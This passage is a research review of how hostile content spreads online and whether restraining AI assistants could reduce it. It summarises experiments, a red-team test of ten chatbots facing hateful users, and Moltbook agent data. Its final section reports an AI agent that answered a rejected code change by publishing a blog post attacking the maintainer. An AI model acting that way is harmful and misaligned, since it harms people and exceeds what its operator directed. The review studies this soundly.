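All of this evidence is observational, so researchers can mistake one kind of contagion for the other. People resemble their friends, so if Eva shares an attack after Cleo and Dev have, she may be responding to both of them, or all three may simply dislike the same person. Researchers also see when Eva posts but not when she decided to. If one exposure persuaded her on Monday and she posted on Wednesday, several more contacts may have shared the attack by then, making it look as if she needed several exposures. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion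 from local network view* (2024) simulated such delays on a Twitter network, using data on a hashtag from France's yellow vest protests.

*Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026) describes further obstacles in records from two product-review sites. Large cascades, which reveal the most about the mechanism, were very rare, and overlapping cascades interfered with one another.

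Experiments avoid some of these problems. Mønsted and colleagues ran 39 automated Twitter accounts with about 25,000 followers in total, many of whom followed several of the accounts. The accounts promoted eight new hashtags together, so the researchers knew that users had not already seen them from friends. Their model of complex contagion fitted the retweets better than their model of simple contagion, regardless of how likely they assumed a user was to notice a tweet.

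The threshold in their model was soft, so even one source had some chance of causing a retweet. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to follow one automated account or many, so users who followed many may have been more inclined to retweet anything.

The hashtags were harmless, and included #getyourflushot, #highfiveastranger and #turkeyface, a game of putting celebrities' faces on turkeys. *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), a nationwide Twitter experiment in Indonesia, also found evidence that several endorsements mattered, but it was about vaccination. Sharing an insult carries a different social risk, which neither experiment measured.

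A single post can also spread through both simple contagion, where one contact is enough, and complex contagion, where people need several. *Competition between simple and complex contagion on temporal networks* (Andres, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, 2024) simulated people who sometimes respond in the first way and sometimes in the second. Under some conditions, simple contagion dominated at first and built up enough sharers for complex contagion to take over. In such cases, early restraint could delay or prevent the faster second stage, and would do more than the same restraint later.

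### A few accounts start most large cascades

*Hatemongers ride on echo chambers* attributes 88% of cascades with more than 50 shares on Gab, and 56% on Twitter, to users who post a great deal of hate. These figures include cascades of harmless posts, so they show how much reach such users have, not how much of the hate they produce. *Hate begets Hate* (2019) also found that hateful users held prominent positions on Gab and that new users were becoming hateful faster over time.

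False content shows a similar imbalance. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found that fake or extremely biased news made up 25% of tweets linking to news outlets in the five months before the vote. The share fell to 12% when adjusted for how much each user posted, which means the people who spread such material were unusually active. Automated accounts that spread fake news were also much more active than those that spread other news.

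Raw platform data can exaggerate the influence of a few accounts, however, because platforms record every reshare as coming from the original poster. When DeVerna and colleagues inferred who had passed posts to whom, influence was more widely distributed. On Twitter, the most influential 5% of accounts before and after this correction overlapped by only about 10%. Intermediaries like Cleo may therefore matter more than they appear to in the raw data, which would strengthen the case for restraint by ordinary users.

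If a random 10% of users in a community have assistants that always hold back, the assistants will stop 10% of the hostile posts on average, even if a few users write most of them. But the result in any one community depends heavily on which users have these assistants. If ten accounts produce most of the abuse, there is a 35% chance that none of them has one.

Assistants would also stop fewer hostile posts on average if the heaviest posters avoided them. If the same 10% of users were restrained, but none were among the 5% who post most, assistants would stop only about 2% of hostile posts.

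Ordinary users could still choose not to share those posts, but few may be in a position to make that choice. In Huang's coded cascades, only 4% to 12% of reposters belonged to a different community from the author. *Finding polarized communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (Pena, MacCarron and O'Sullivan, 2025) likewise found that very little passed between the two sides in more than 31,000 retweet cascades about Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum.

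## Field experiments that reduced sharing

Field experiments measure how people respond to restraint, whereas Huang's Bluesky simulations had to rely on assumptions about it. The experiments described here used videos, forwarding limits, prompts and fact-checks, not AI assistants, to make real users share less. A few also recorded whether other people then shared less, as the firebreak idea requires.

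### Celebrity videos in Nigeria

The closest test took place on X in Nigeria. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) followed 73,136 users who had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts expressing hatred of a Nigerian ethnic group. They grouped users who often mentioned one another into clusters and randomly assigned each cluster to treatment or control. They then switched each user's assignment with 18% probability, so that some treated users had mostly untreated contacts and vice versa.

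For 20 weeks from November 2023, X could show users in the treatment group an advert in which seven Nigerian musicians, actors and comedians asked people to stop posting hate about other ethnic groups. It reached 45.8% of them. The treatment group, including users the advert didn't reach, posted 2.5% less hate than the control group (p = 0.032, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time). If the advert affected only the users it reached, they posted about 5.5% less hate (2.5/0.458).

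These percentages are based on the logarithm of one plus each user's number of hate posts, which keeps a few prolific accounts from dominating the average. They describe the change in a typical user's hate posts better than the change in the total number.

Treated users also posted 4.6% less overall. Hate posts fell no more than other posts did, so the videos may simply have made people use X less. An assistant with the same effect would reduce other posts as much as hateful ones. Hate posts fell by 3.2% among the half of users whose earlier posts contained the least hate, and by 1.9% among the other half, a drop too small to distinguish from no change.

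Jahani and colleagues report that about 75% of the effect persisted over the four months after the campaign. They estimated how strongly each user's change during the campaign predicted the same user's change afterwards, and took that as the fraction of the treatment effect that lasted. They did not calculate the figure by comparing the treated and control groups in those months. But people who start posting less for any reason, such as a new job, often continue to post less, so the figure could be high even if the effect of the videos had faded.

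The trial found no spillover between participants. Untreated users whose contacts were mostly treated posted about as much hate as those whose contacts were mostly untreated (p = 0.77). This is weak evidence against a firebreak, because participants had little opportunity to influence one another. Only 3.4% of the accounts they reposted belonged to other participants, and about 78% of the accounts a user reposted in one month did not appear in that user's reposts the next month.

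### Authors with treated audiences

Jahani and colleagues then looked at 400 authors outside the trial whose posts participants had often reposted. By chance, some had a larger share of their audience treated than others. For each extra percentage point treated, reposts of the author's hate posts fell by 2.9% among participants (p = 0.019) and by 2.1% among everyone else (p = 0.075).

The result for everyone else matters most for a firebreak, since those people never received the videos. It is also the less certain of the two, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.4% to a rise of 0.24%. When the researchers measured each author's audience by giving more weight to reposts of more hateful material, the falls shrank to 0.86% and 0.83%, and neither was statistically significant. Authors with more treated people in their audience also lost more of their previous hate reposters, and this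 result held under both ways of measuring the audience.

The paper's most striking number, an average fall of about 53% in hate reposts for these authors, is an extrapolation. The researchers compared authors with somewhat more and somewhat fewer treated followers, then extended the resulting line down to an audience with no treated people. If each point removes 2.9% of the remaining reposts, an exposure of about 26 points gives 1 − 0.971²⁶, or roughly 53%. Repeating the calculation with the two ends of the confidence interval for participants gives a range of 13% to 76%. The researchers also assume that every point has the same effect.

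Treated participants cut their hate reposts by 2.6% on average, so treating one more per cent of an author's audience should directly remove only about 0.03% of that author's reposts. The estimated falls are surprisingly large, at about 80 to 110 times that figure. In a branching process, this much amplification would require an R of about 0.99. Unless participants cut their reposts of these authors far more than their reposts of others, an overestimate from a small sample is at least as plausible as a real effect of this size.

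### Restraint through a ranking system

If the fall among outsiders is real, broken chains probably didn't cause it. When participants stop relaying a post, outsiders who would have seen it through them no longer repost it, while those who found it independently still do. A smaller share of outsiders' reposts should therefore come after participants' reposts. Jahani and colleagues found no such change. If broken chains had caused the whole 2.1% fall, and about half of outsiders' reposts normally came after participants', the study's measure of this order should have dropped by at least 1% for each extra point of treated audience. The confidence interval included drops of only up to 0.32%.

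The researchers think X's ranking system responded instead, by showing posts with fewer reposts to fewer people. They couldn't test this directly because they had no access to the ranking system. The effect was concentrated among authors who posted less than the median, which the researchers interpret as a loss of visibility for smaller accounts.

Unlike a firebreak, this mechanism would not need assistants to be in the right places if the ranking system counts reposts. Losing Ben's share would then lower a post's count as much as losing Cleo's, even though nobody follows Ben. Random adoption would therefore be less of a handicap. Ranking could also extend the effect of restraint to star-like cascades such as Huang's coded ones.

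However, it would make restraint dependent on the platform, because a company can change its ranking formula at any time and group chats don't rank messages. Legitimate posts that assistants wrongly withheld would also lose visibility. And if the formula counts replies as a sign of interest, an assistant that helps its user argue with a hostile post could raise that post's ranking.

Other evidence on recommendations is mixed. Twitter reported in its *2020 election update* (2020) that when it stopped recommending posts liked by a user's contacts for a period, it saw no statistically significant change in the prevalence of misinformation and no meaningful fall in reports of abuse. By contrast, Ershov and Morales found in their working paper *Sharing News Left and Right* that people shared less news after Facebook changed its feed algorithm to make some content less visible.

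### Making people pause

Platforms have also tried to slow sharing without judging each post. WhatsApp limited users to forwarding a message to five others at once. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) assessed such limits with an epidemic model and data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the model, the limits delayed messages considerably but didn't stop highly viral ones from spreading through public groups.

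The branching process suggests why, since R would still be 5 if everyone who received a message forwarded it to five people, and a determined user can forward it again. De Freitas Melo and colleagues also used a model in which people who start spreading a message never stop, which makes delay a more likely result than the message dying out. The study therefore supports the conclusion that forwarding limits slow viral content, but it didn't measure how much total forwarding fell.

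In October 2020, Twitter tried a different kind of friction. When users pressed the retweet button, it prompted them to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". Twitter reported 23% fewer retweets, 26% more quote tweets and 20% less sharing overall. These figures imply that quote tweets made up about 6% of sharing before the change, and that only about 7% of the lost retweets reappeared as quote tweets.

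The figures compare sharing before and after the change, with no control group and during an unusual election. The prompt also produced little reflection, since 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. Twitter restored the old button that December.

The fall was also poorly targeted. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) found that retweets of US news outlets fell by more than 15% on average, but no more for outlets with poor factual records than for better ones. Retweets fell by about 20% for liberal outlets and 5% for conservative ones, a gap Ershov and Morales attribute mainly to conservative users changing their behaviour less when prompted. Visits to the outlets' websites also fell, according to the abstract of the journal version, so readers didn't fully make up for the missing links by reaching the sites another way.

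An assistant that only asks "are you sure?" might have similar problems. It would reduce sharing most among people who are easy to discourage, and those may not be the people who share hostile content. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several interventions in a randomized experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. Reminding people about misinformation worked best. It reduced the sharing of false news and increased the sharing of true news, and an extra confirmation click can't be expected to do both.

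Software can show prompts more selectively if it checks the draft first. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) describes a Twitter experiment that prompted users to reconsider offensive replies before sending them. Prompted users sent fewer offensive replies, and their other participation in conversations did not fall. The experiment is one of the closest parallels to an assistant that offers a milder draft.

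Repeated prompts were somewhat less effective, though, and users became more likely to send the offensive reply with each one. The experiment also counted a reply as offensive only if it scored above a preset threshold, so a slightly softened insult could count as a success. Hostile replies fell, which is one of the four possible goals for a firebreak, but the experiment didn't measure whether the posts they responded to spread less.

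### Notes under misleading posts

The most detailed evidence on restraint and cascades comes from Community Notes. X lets volunteers write a correction to a misleading post and displays it once raters with differing views find it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes, of which 6,757 later displayed one. The researchers compared each of these 6,757 posts with a weighted average of posts that had followed the same path until the note appeared but never displayed one themselves.

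| Measure | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The notes reduced total spread, but most of the potential benefit was lost because they arrived late. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found an even larger effect in a bigger sample, where reposts fell by 62% once a note was visible. But half of all notes took more than 18.1 hours to appear, and half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours typically came within about six hours. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) puts the average delay at 15 hours, by which time a post has had almost 80% of its reach. If a note halves the last fifth of a post's reposts, the total falls by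 only a tenth.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that the group behind the large estimate found no effect on engagement with misinformation in another analysis. Delay may also explain this difference. A note can strongly affect the posts that carry it while barely changing total engagement with misinformation across a platform, especially since X displayed only about 10% of the notes in Chuai and colleagues' data. Assistants would have an advantage because they act when someone tries to share a post, including in its first hour.

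The difference between reposts and views is more informative about firebreaks. After a note appeared, reposts fell by almost half, but new views fell by only 13.5%. Most viewers evidently didn't need the lost reposts to see these posts.

These figures imply a leverage of roughly 1.4. For every 100 reposts expected without a note, 46 did not happen. About 13.5 of those were lost because fewer people saw the post, assuming the people who missed it would have reposted at the usual rate. The other 32.6 were reposts that people who saw the post chose not to make. Each withheld repost therefore prevented about 0.4 others. This leverage is higher than the best value Price and colleagues found for wildfire, but far below the 10 that a branching process gives when R is 0.9. Some of the fall in views may have come from ranking instead of broken repost chains, and people may respond differently to insults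 than to false claims.

Notes changed the shape of cascades. Among posts that gained the same number of reposts after that point, those with notes had cascades that were shallower but no narrower. The researchers suggest that notes had more influence on people who received a post through a chain of reposts than on those who got it directly from the author. Direct followers may share the author's beliefs or feel more loyal. If people reached through a chain are also more willing to accept an assistant's refusal, refusals would work best in tree-like cascades, where they are also most useful.

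Corrections can backfire when they draw attention to a post that people had stopped reading. When a correction appeared more than 47 hours after the post, later views rose by 13.6% and replies by 27.0%, although reposts and likes still fell. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) followed users after a visible correction and found no detectable drop in their misleading posts.

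### Arguing back

Actively opposing hostile content can have side effects that withholding the content doesn't. Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2024), in *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits*, studied newcomers to 25 hate communities on Reddit. They compared people whose first comment received a reply with similar people who got none. Polite opposition barely affected whether newcomers posted in the community again, but they were about 12% less likely to post again after a single reply that opposed the community's views and attacked the newcomer.

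Those newcomers stayed on Reddit and were no less active across the site than the comparison group, so some of their hostility may have moved elsewhere. In a university article about the work, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024), Keith Burghardt, one of the researchers, warns that attacking replies could start "flame wars" and push people towards more extreme forums. A reply that attacks a person is itself hostile content, so an assistant that drafted one would add to the problem.

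Only about 31% of the replies that the main model labelled as counterspeech really were counterspeech, although the study's findings were similar with a more precise combination of models. The weak effect of polite opposition doesn't contradict the field experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, in which appeals to take a minority's perspective reduced hate, because Hickey and colleagues measured whether newcomers kept posting in a community, not how hateful their posts were or how far they spread.

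### Why small effects need large trials

The Nigerian trial was the largest of its kind but still barely large enough. Its main estimate had a standard error of 1.19 percentage points. By the usual convention, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is 3.3%. The true effect could easily be smaller, and when a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, a statistically significant estimate tends to be too large. Reliably detecting a 1% fall with the same design would take about 810,000 users.

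Cascades are harder still to study, because their sizes vary so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a proportional fall of δ, a simple comparison needs about

n = 15.7 × (SD/mean)²/δ²

cascades in each group, where SD is the standard deviation of cascade size. Consider again the 1,000 hostile posts of which 990 get two shares and ten get 5,000. Their average is 52 and their standard deviation is about 497. Detecting a 5% fall in the average would take about 574,000 posts in each group.

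Taking logarithms, as Jahani and colleagues did, makes the problem much easier but changes the question, because most of the weight then goes to the 990 posts that hardly anyone shared. A trial could find that assistants shrink the typical hostile cascade and miss that they failed to affect the ten posts that did almost all the damage.

Researchers can reduce the sample size they need by using each user's or community's past behaviour to predict what would have happened without treatment. They can also count how often cascades exceed a fixed size, such as 1,000 shares, so that one enormous cascade can't determine the result. But cascades that large are so rare that this approach still requires very large samples.

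### When the control group changes too

A firebreak works only if treating one person affects others, but ordinary randomized trials assume it doesn't. Suppose half of all users get an assistant that stops 20% of their hostile reshares, so that e is 0.1 overall, and suppose R is 0.9. Total hostile reshares fall by 53%. Because everyone sees fewer hostile posts, reshares fall by 47% among untreated users and 58% among treated users. Comparing the two groups would show only that treated users reshare 20% less than untreated users, which misses most of the effect.

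A trial can also overestimate the effect on total sharing. If untreated users made up for every reshare that treated users withheld, total sharing wouldn't change. But treated users would still share a third less than untreated ones, so the trial would appear to have succeeded.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports that X's own test of Community Notes found that notes made individual users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misinformation, but such a test can't easily show how many people the posts reached in total. An experiment during the 2020 US election has a similar limitation. It removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds while everyone else went on resharing, so it tested the effects of exposure and not whether total spread would fall.

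Assigning whole clusters of connected people to the same group keeps more of the spillover within that group, but the trial then needs more people to have the same statistical power. If each cluster has m members whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, it needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as a trial that assigns individuals. With clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 11 times as many. Smaller clusters require fewer people but contain less of the spillover. In the Nigerian trial, for example, participants mostly reposted people outside the trial.

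### A trial of assistants

A convincing trial would assign treatment by community, using chat servers, forums or large messaging groups whose members mostly share with one another. Everyone in the trial who wanted an assistant would have one. In treated communities, some assistants would decline or soften hostile requests, while the others would handle them as usual. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of restraint from the effect of having an assistant at all.

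An experiment should vary the fraction of restraining assistants between communities, for example 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. The most important comparison would be between people without restraining assistants in different communities. If they shared less hostile content where more of their neighbours had restraining assistants, withheld shares would be preventing further shares. Testing several fractions would also show whether the effect rises smoothly, as in a branching process, or jumps at some level, as in Watts's threshold model.

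The trial would need to count every hostile share in a community, including those people sent by hand after an assistant refused, and follow consenting members to other platforms to see whether the hostility had moved there. It would record how many people saw each post, how large the biggest cascades became and how quickly they grew. To estimate how often the assistants refused harmless messages, human raters would need to judge a sample of the refused messages without knowing which communities had restraining assistants. Researchers could study hostile posts that arose naturally, without planting any.

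On a platform with a ranked feed, spillover can reach anyone, so even large clusters may not contain it. Researchers could adapt the Nigerian method by following outside authors whose audiences happened to contain different numbers of restraining assistants. With the platform's cooperation, they could also test the role of ranking by having the feed ignore repost counts when ranking a random half of hostile posts. If restraint reduced spread equally in both halves, it would be working by breaking chains of reposts, but if it reduced spread only where reposts counted, ranking would be responsible.

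The size of such a trial depends on how much communities differ. If the standard deviation of their monthly hostile shares equals the mean, and past and current levels correlate at 0.8, a trial comparing restraint with no restraint would need about 560 communities in each group to detect a 10% fall, and about 2,260 to detect a 5% fall. If assistants stopped only 2% of hostile reshares and R was 0.5, reshares would fall by about 4%, and detecting that fall would take about 3,700 communities in each group under the same assumptions. Only a large platform or assistant provider could readily run a trial of that size.

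## What AI assistants do when they draft, share or reply to hostile content

So far e, the fraction of would-be hostile shares that assistants stop, has been an assumed number. Its real value depends on how assistants handle hostile content when they help people write, decide whether to share posts, and reply to other accounts. Researchers have studied all three roles, but none of the studies measured e directly.

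### Helping people write

When Cleo asks for a sharper attack on the nurse, the effect on the cascade depends on whether her assistant writes it. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) studied a similar situation in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a large test of how ten chatbots treat hateful users. They ran it for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. Two analysts posed as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. Some of these invented users were merely curious, some already held extreme views, and some wanted to act on them.

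The analysts opened each conversation with two standard prompts, then followed a loose script, and collected 1,800 responses. They classified every response and scored its risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical), counting 4 and 5 as high.

| System | Most common response | Share of its responses | Average risk | High-risk responses out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Challenge with guidance | 75% | 1.1 | 0 |
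| Grok | Challenge with guidance | 76% | 1.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | Challenge with guidance | 72% | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Challenge with guidance | 62% | 1.4 | 2 |
| Character.ai | Challenge | 45% | 1.6 | 5 |
| Meta AI | Deflection | 22% | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini | Challenge with guidance | 51% | 1.9 | 14 |
| Replika | Uncritical agreement | 43% | 2.2 | 6 |
| Nomi | Uncritical agreement | 49% | 2.2 | 22 |
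| Arya | Encouragement | 76% | 4.2 | 162 |

Arya belongs to Gab, the loosely moderated network. Across the other nine systems, about 55% of responses challenged the user, 20% agreed uncritically and only 2% refused to continue. But challenging Cleo does not stop hostile content from spreading if the assistant then writes her post. The analysts also discussed hateful ideas with the systems rather than asking for posts to publish, so these percentages are not refusal rates for drafting. Chen and Chen's 7.5% is such a rate, but it comes from one small model and a set that included harmless comments.

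The differences between systems matter more than the average. Suppose 95% of hateful users talk to the nine mainstream systems, where one response in 30 is high-risk, and 5% talk to Arya, where nine in ten responses are. The Arya users would receive about 59% of all high-risk responses. If drafting requests follow the same pattern, a few permissive assistants could supply most of the hostile drafts.

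Mainstream systems also challenged prompts at different rates depending on the target: 61% of antisemitic prompts, 56% of anti-migrant prompts and 49% of misogynistic ones. They challenged users who wanted to act (56%) only slightly more often than users who were just curious (53%).

Average risk in mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Protection therefore seems leaky, since a system that refuses the first request may well not refuse the fifth. But the analysts pressed harder where a system had already yielded, which may explain part of the rise.

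Character.ai, Replika and Nomi, which are companion apps that simulate a friend, produced 33 of the 54 high-risk responses from mainstream systems. Some of the extra risk may come from the set-up rather than the products, because Dukić and colleagues configured the simulated friends to be edgy, judgement-free and unafraid to speak the truth. Comparisons between products also need care because the versions tested, such as ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the newest.

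### More words, fewer replies

An assistant can affect hostile sharing by changing how much people write, even if it refuses no requests. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five on a discussion site built for the study. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested opening lines, feedback on drafts, or suggested replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

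All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged about 19 words without AI and about 29 with the chatbot. Participants with the chatbot or the suggested replies also became more likely to say that AI would make them join online discussions. But every tool led to more dislikes, and none improved how people rated the comments they read.

If that willingness led to more hostile posts, it could cancel out the effect of the assistant's restraint. An assistant that helped its users write 25% more hostile posts but stopped 20% of the new total would leave the number unchanged, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

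People also wrote most of their comments themselves. In the chatbot groups, only 13% to 16% of final comments overlapped directly with the AI's text. A refusal does little to stop someone who wanted ideas and was going to write the comment anyway. Advice also had limited effect, at least on light subjects. After feedback on a comment about cats and dogs, people left their draft unchanged 42% of the time. When the subject was universal basic income, the most common revision was to the argument.

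When offered suggested replies, participants picked agreeing ones 49% of the time and disagreeing ones 21%, and they preferred agreement more strongly on politics than on pets. An agreeing reply to the post about the nurse would support the attack, so a tool that offers one polite reply of each kind could add to the hostility, because people tend to prefer the agreeing one. The study by Møller and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because its participants discussed cats, oats and basic income, which gave them little reason to attack anyone.

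*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media sites. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, and toxicity did not systematically rise. But they also engaged less with the threads, and their comments came to resemble the summaries.

Fewer replies under an attack would help its target. But if summaries reduce engagement with every thread equally, they would shrink legitimate discussion as much as abuse, which is also the weakness of Twitter's prompt to add a comment. How closely a summary resembles the comments also matters. For example, whether a summary of the thread about the nurse repeated the word "parasite" could make a real difference.

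### Deciding whether to pass a post on

An assistant that runs its own account can share a post without a person clicking "share". Baumann and Starnini simulated this by telling each agent that it was "a user on a social media platform that tries to maximize engagement". They showed the agent a post, told it how many accounts it followed and how many of those supported the post, and asked it to answer only yes or no on whether to reshare it.

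The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small open model. Before simulating any cascades, they asked it the question 200 times for every combination of post, m and k, with k up to 155. The fraction of yes answers, f(m, k), is the chance that an agent shares the post at one exposure.

Agents almost always shared a post when all their contacts had shared it, and almost never when only a small fraction had. Between those extremes, the threshold for sharing was neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number of contacts. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The next table shows when sharing became more likely than not.

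| Accounts the agent follows (k) | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

Well-connected agents therefore had lower thresholds than Watts's threshold model implies. If the threshold had stayed at 30%, an agent that followed 152 accounts would have waited for about 46 of them, but these agents waited for only 12 to 18. As hubs, such agents would be much weaker firebreaks than agents with a fixed fractional threshold.

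The content of a post affected sharing most when agents had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it with probability 0.82. For the other three posts, two against migration and one about defunding the police, the probability was at most 0.23.

Saying no once did not settle the matter, because the simulation put the question again each time another contact shared. The chance that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have is

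1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

An agent with a 10% chance of sharing hostile content at each exposure has a 41% chance of sharing it at least once over five exposures. An assistant that usually doesn't share such content can therefore still be a poor barrier in a network that exposes it repeatedly.

In the full simulations, the tipping point is the fraction of agents that must start a cascade for it to reach at least half the network. It ranged across posts from 5.9% to 20.6% on a random network with five contacts per agent, and from 5.6% to 14.7% on a network with hubs and about six contacts per agent. The lowest tipping point was 3%, for the gun post on the sparse network.

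Even 3% of 1,000 agents is 30 accounts sharing at once. Populations like these would mostly ignore a post from one stranger, but a coordinated group could start widespread sharing. An agent that holds back would help by adding no share of its own and, since the others see both k and m, by making them less likely to share.

These results show that AI agents can keep a cascade going as well as stop one. They don't show how often assistants would do either, because Baumann and Starnini tested one small model under one instruction. The four posts were short political slogans, which the researchers chose for their contested topics and not as examples of hate. The agents had no memory and no user whose wishes they might follow.

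If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, the researchers also drew yes or no at random, so an assistant that always declined would have shared a post half the time. A test of restraint would have to count such a refusal as a no, use hostile posts, and compare the instruction to maximize engagement with other instructions.

The method would suit that test well. Once the researchers had measured f(m, k), standard cascade theory accurately predicted the outcome of the full simulations, including most of the tipping points. Predictions that averaged over k were much worse and usually overestimated the size of cascades. A company could therefore estimate how its agents would spread a post before releasing them, although measuring every k up to 155 took about two million queries per post. On networks with hubs, the responses of the best-connected agents matter most, so the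 researchers suggest auditing those agents first.

### Replying on a network of AI agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, provides far more data on how agents reply. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used a language classifier to label 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from the site as negative, neutral or positive. The data run from late January to early May 2026.

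Negative posts drew 1.54 comments each on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts. But only 30% of the replies to negative content were themselves negative, while 53% were neutral and 17% positive. Negativity did carry over to some extent, since the negative share fell to about 20% when the researchers shuffled the labels among the replies to remove any link with the original message.

These figures give a rough reproduction number for negativity. Each negative post causes 1.54 × 0.30 = 0.46 negative comments, which is below the critical point of 1. If every negative comment then caused another 0.46, a chain would average 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, negative messages, including the opening post.

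The estimate depends heavily on which comments the archive contains. It holds about 0.5 comments per post, and other researchers have collected far more. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.0 per post, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.1, and *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.5. Those collections cover only the site's first weeks, and commenting may have dropped off later, but the archive may also have missed many comments. If negative posts drew six times as many comments as the archive shows, in line with the *MoltNet* average, each would cause about 2.7 negative comments, well above 1.

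Chains of negativity would still be short, because agents rarely reply to comments. The archive contains 0.13 replies per comment. If 30% of those were negative, R after the first step would be 0.04, or 0.14 if negative comments drew 3.6 times as many replies as the average comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 86% of conversations, no reply received a reply. Their collection misses some deep threads because the site doesn't supply them in full, but every study of the site describes its threads as shallow.

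Shallow threads also make it hard to tell whether an agent that ignores an insult is avoiding conflict or has just moved on to the next item in its feed. Feng and colleagues found that most hostile comments received no reply and that the replies were mostly neutral, which they interpret as a tendency to disengage from conflict. But agents on Moltbook seldom engage with any content, hostile or not. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors never returned to their own threads and that 97% of comments received no upvotes.

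Even the finding that negative posts draw 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones is uncertain, because automated posts may inflate the ratio. In the MoltNet data, 57% of all posts were automated commands for minting a digital token. Such posts probably count as neutral, and few agents would have a reason to comment on them. If half the neutral posts in the archive were minting commands that drew no comments, negative posts would have only about 1.8 times as many comments as the remaining neutral ones.

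### From negativity to hostility

Negative sentiment is much broader than hostile content. When the token commands flooded discussion boards, some agents complained that the spam had crowded out real conversation. A classifier could reasonably label that complaint negative, although it attacks nobody. In the archive, 8.0% of posts were negative. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) labelled 3.7% of an earlier sample of Moltbook posts as toxic, meaning that they harassed, insulted or demeaned someone. Brach and colleagues found that anger was the main emotion in only 63 of more than 200,000 posts.

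Feng and colleagues measured something closer to hostility, open antagonism towards another agent, which they call "conflict". Conflict appeared in 13.7% of comments under hostile posts and 3.6% of those under other posts. When the first comment in a thread was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were also hostile, compared with 11.1% when it was not.

Even among agents, hostility is associated with more hostility. Part of the link may come from the thread's topic, because a topic that provokes one insult can provoke another without any contagion. Agents were still calmer than people overall. Their posts contained about as much conflict as a sample of Reddit posts, but their comments contained much less conflict than human comments did.

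Repeating the estimate with conflict instead of sentiment gives a similar result, with similar uncertainty. If hostile posts drew the MoltNet average of 3.0 comments, each would cause 3.0 × 0.137 = 0.41 hostile comments. If they drew 3.6 times the average, each would cause about 1.5. So one hostile post might provoke more than one hostile comment, but the lack of replies to those comments again stops the chain.

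This limits what can be learned from Moltbook about assistants elsewhere. On a site where people answer each other's comments at length, a 14% or 26% chance of a hostile answer could keep a quarrel going. If each comment drew five replies and 26% of them were hostile, R would be 1.3.

The data also don't isolate how the language models behave without human influence. 10a Labs points out that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People can also post through agents' accounts. Some of both the calm and the abuse on Moltbook therefore comes from its human users.

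### The agent that attacked a maintainer

One agent escalated a disagreement in February 2026, and Willison (2026) described the start of it on his blog that month. The agent, using an account called crabby-rathbun, offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular charting library for Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, turned it down. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

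The post was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh later published a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The operator described supervising the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". After the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent published an apology but kept running for six days after the attack.

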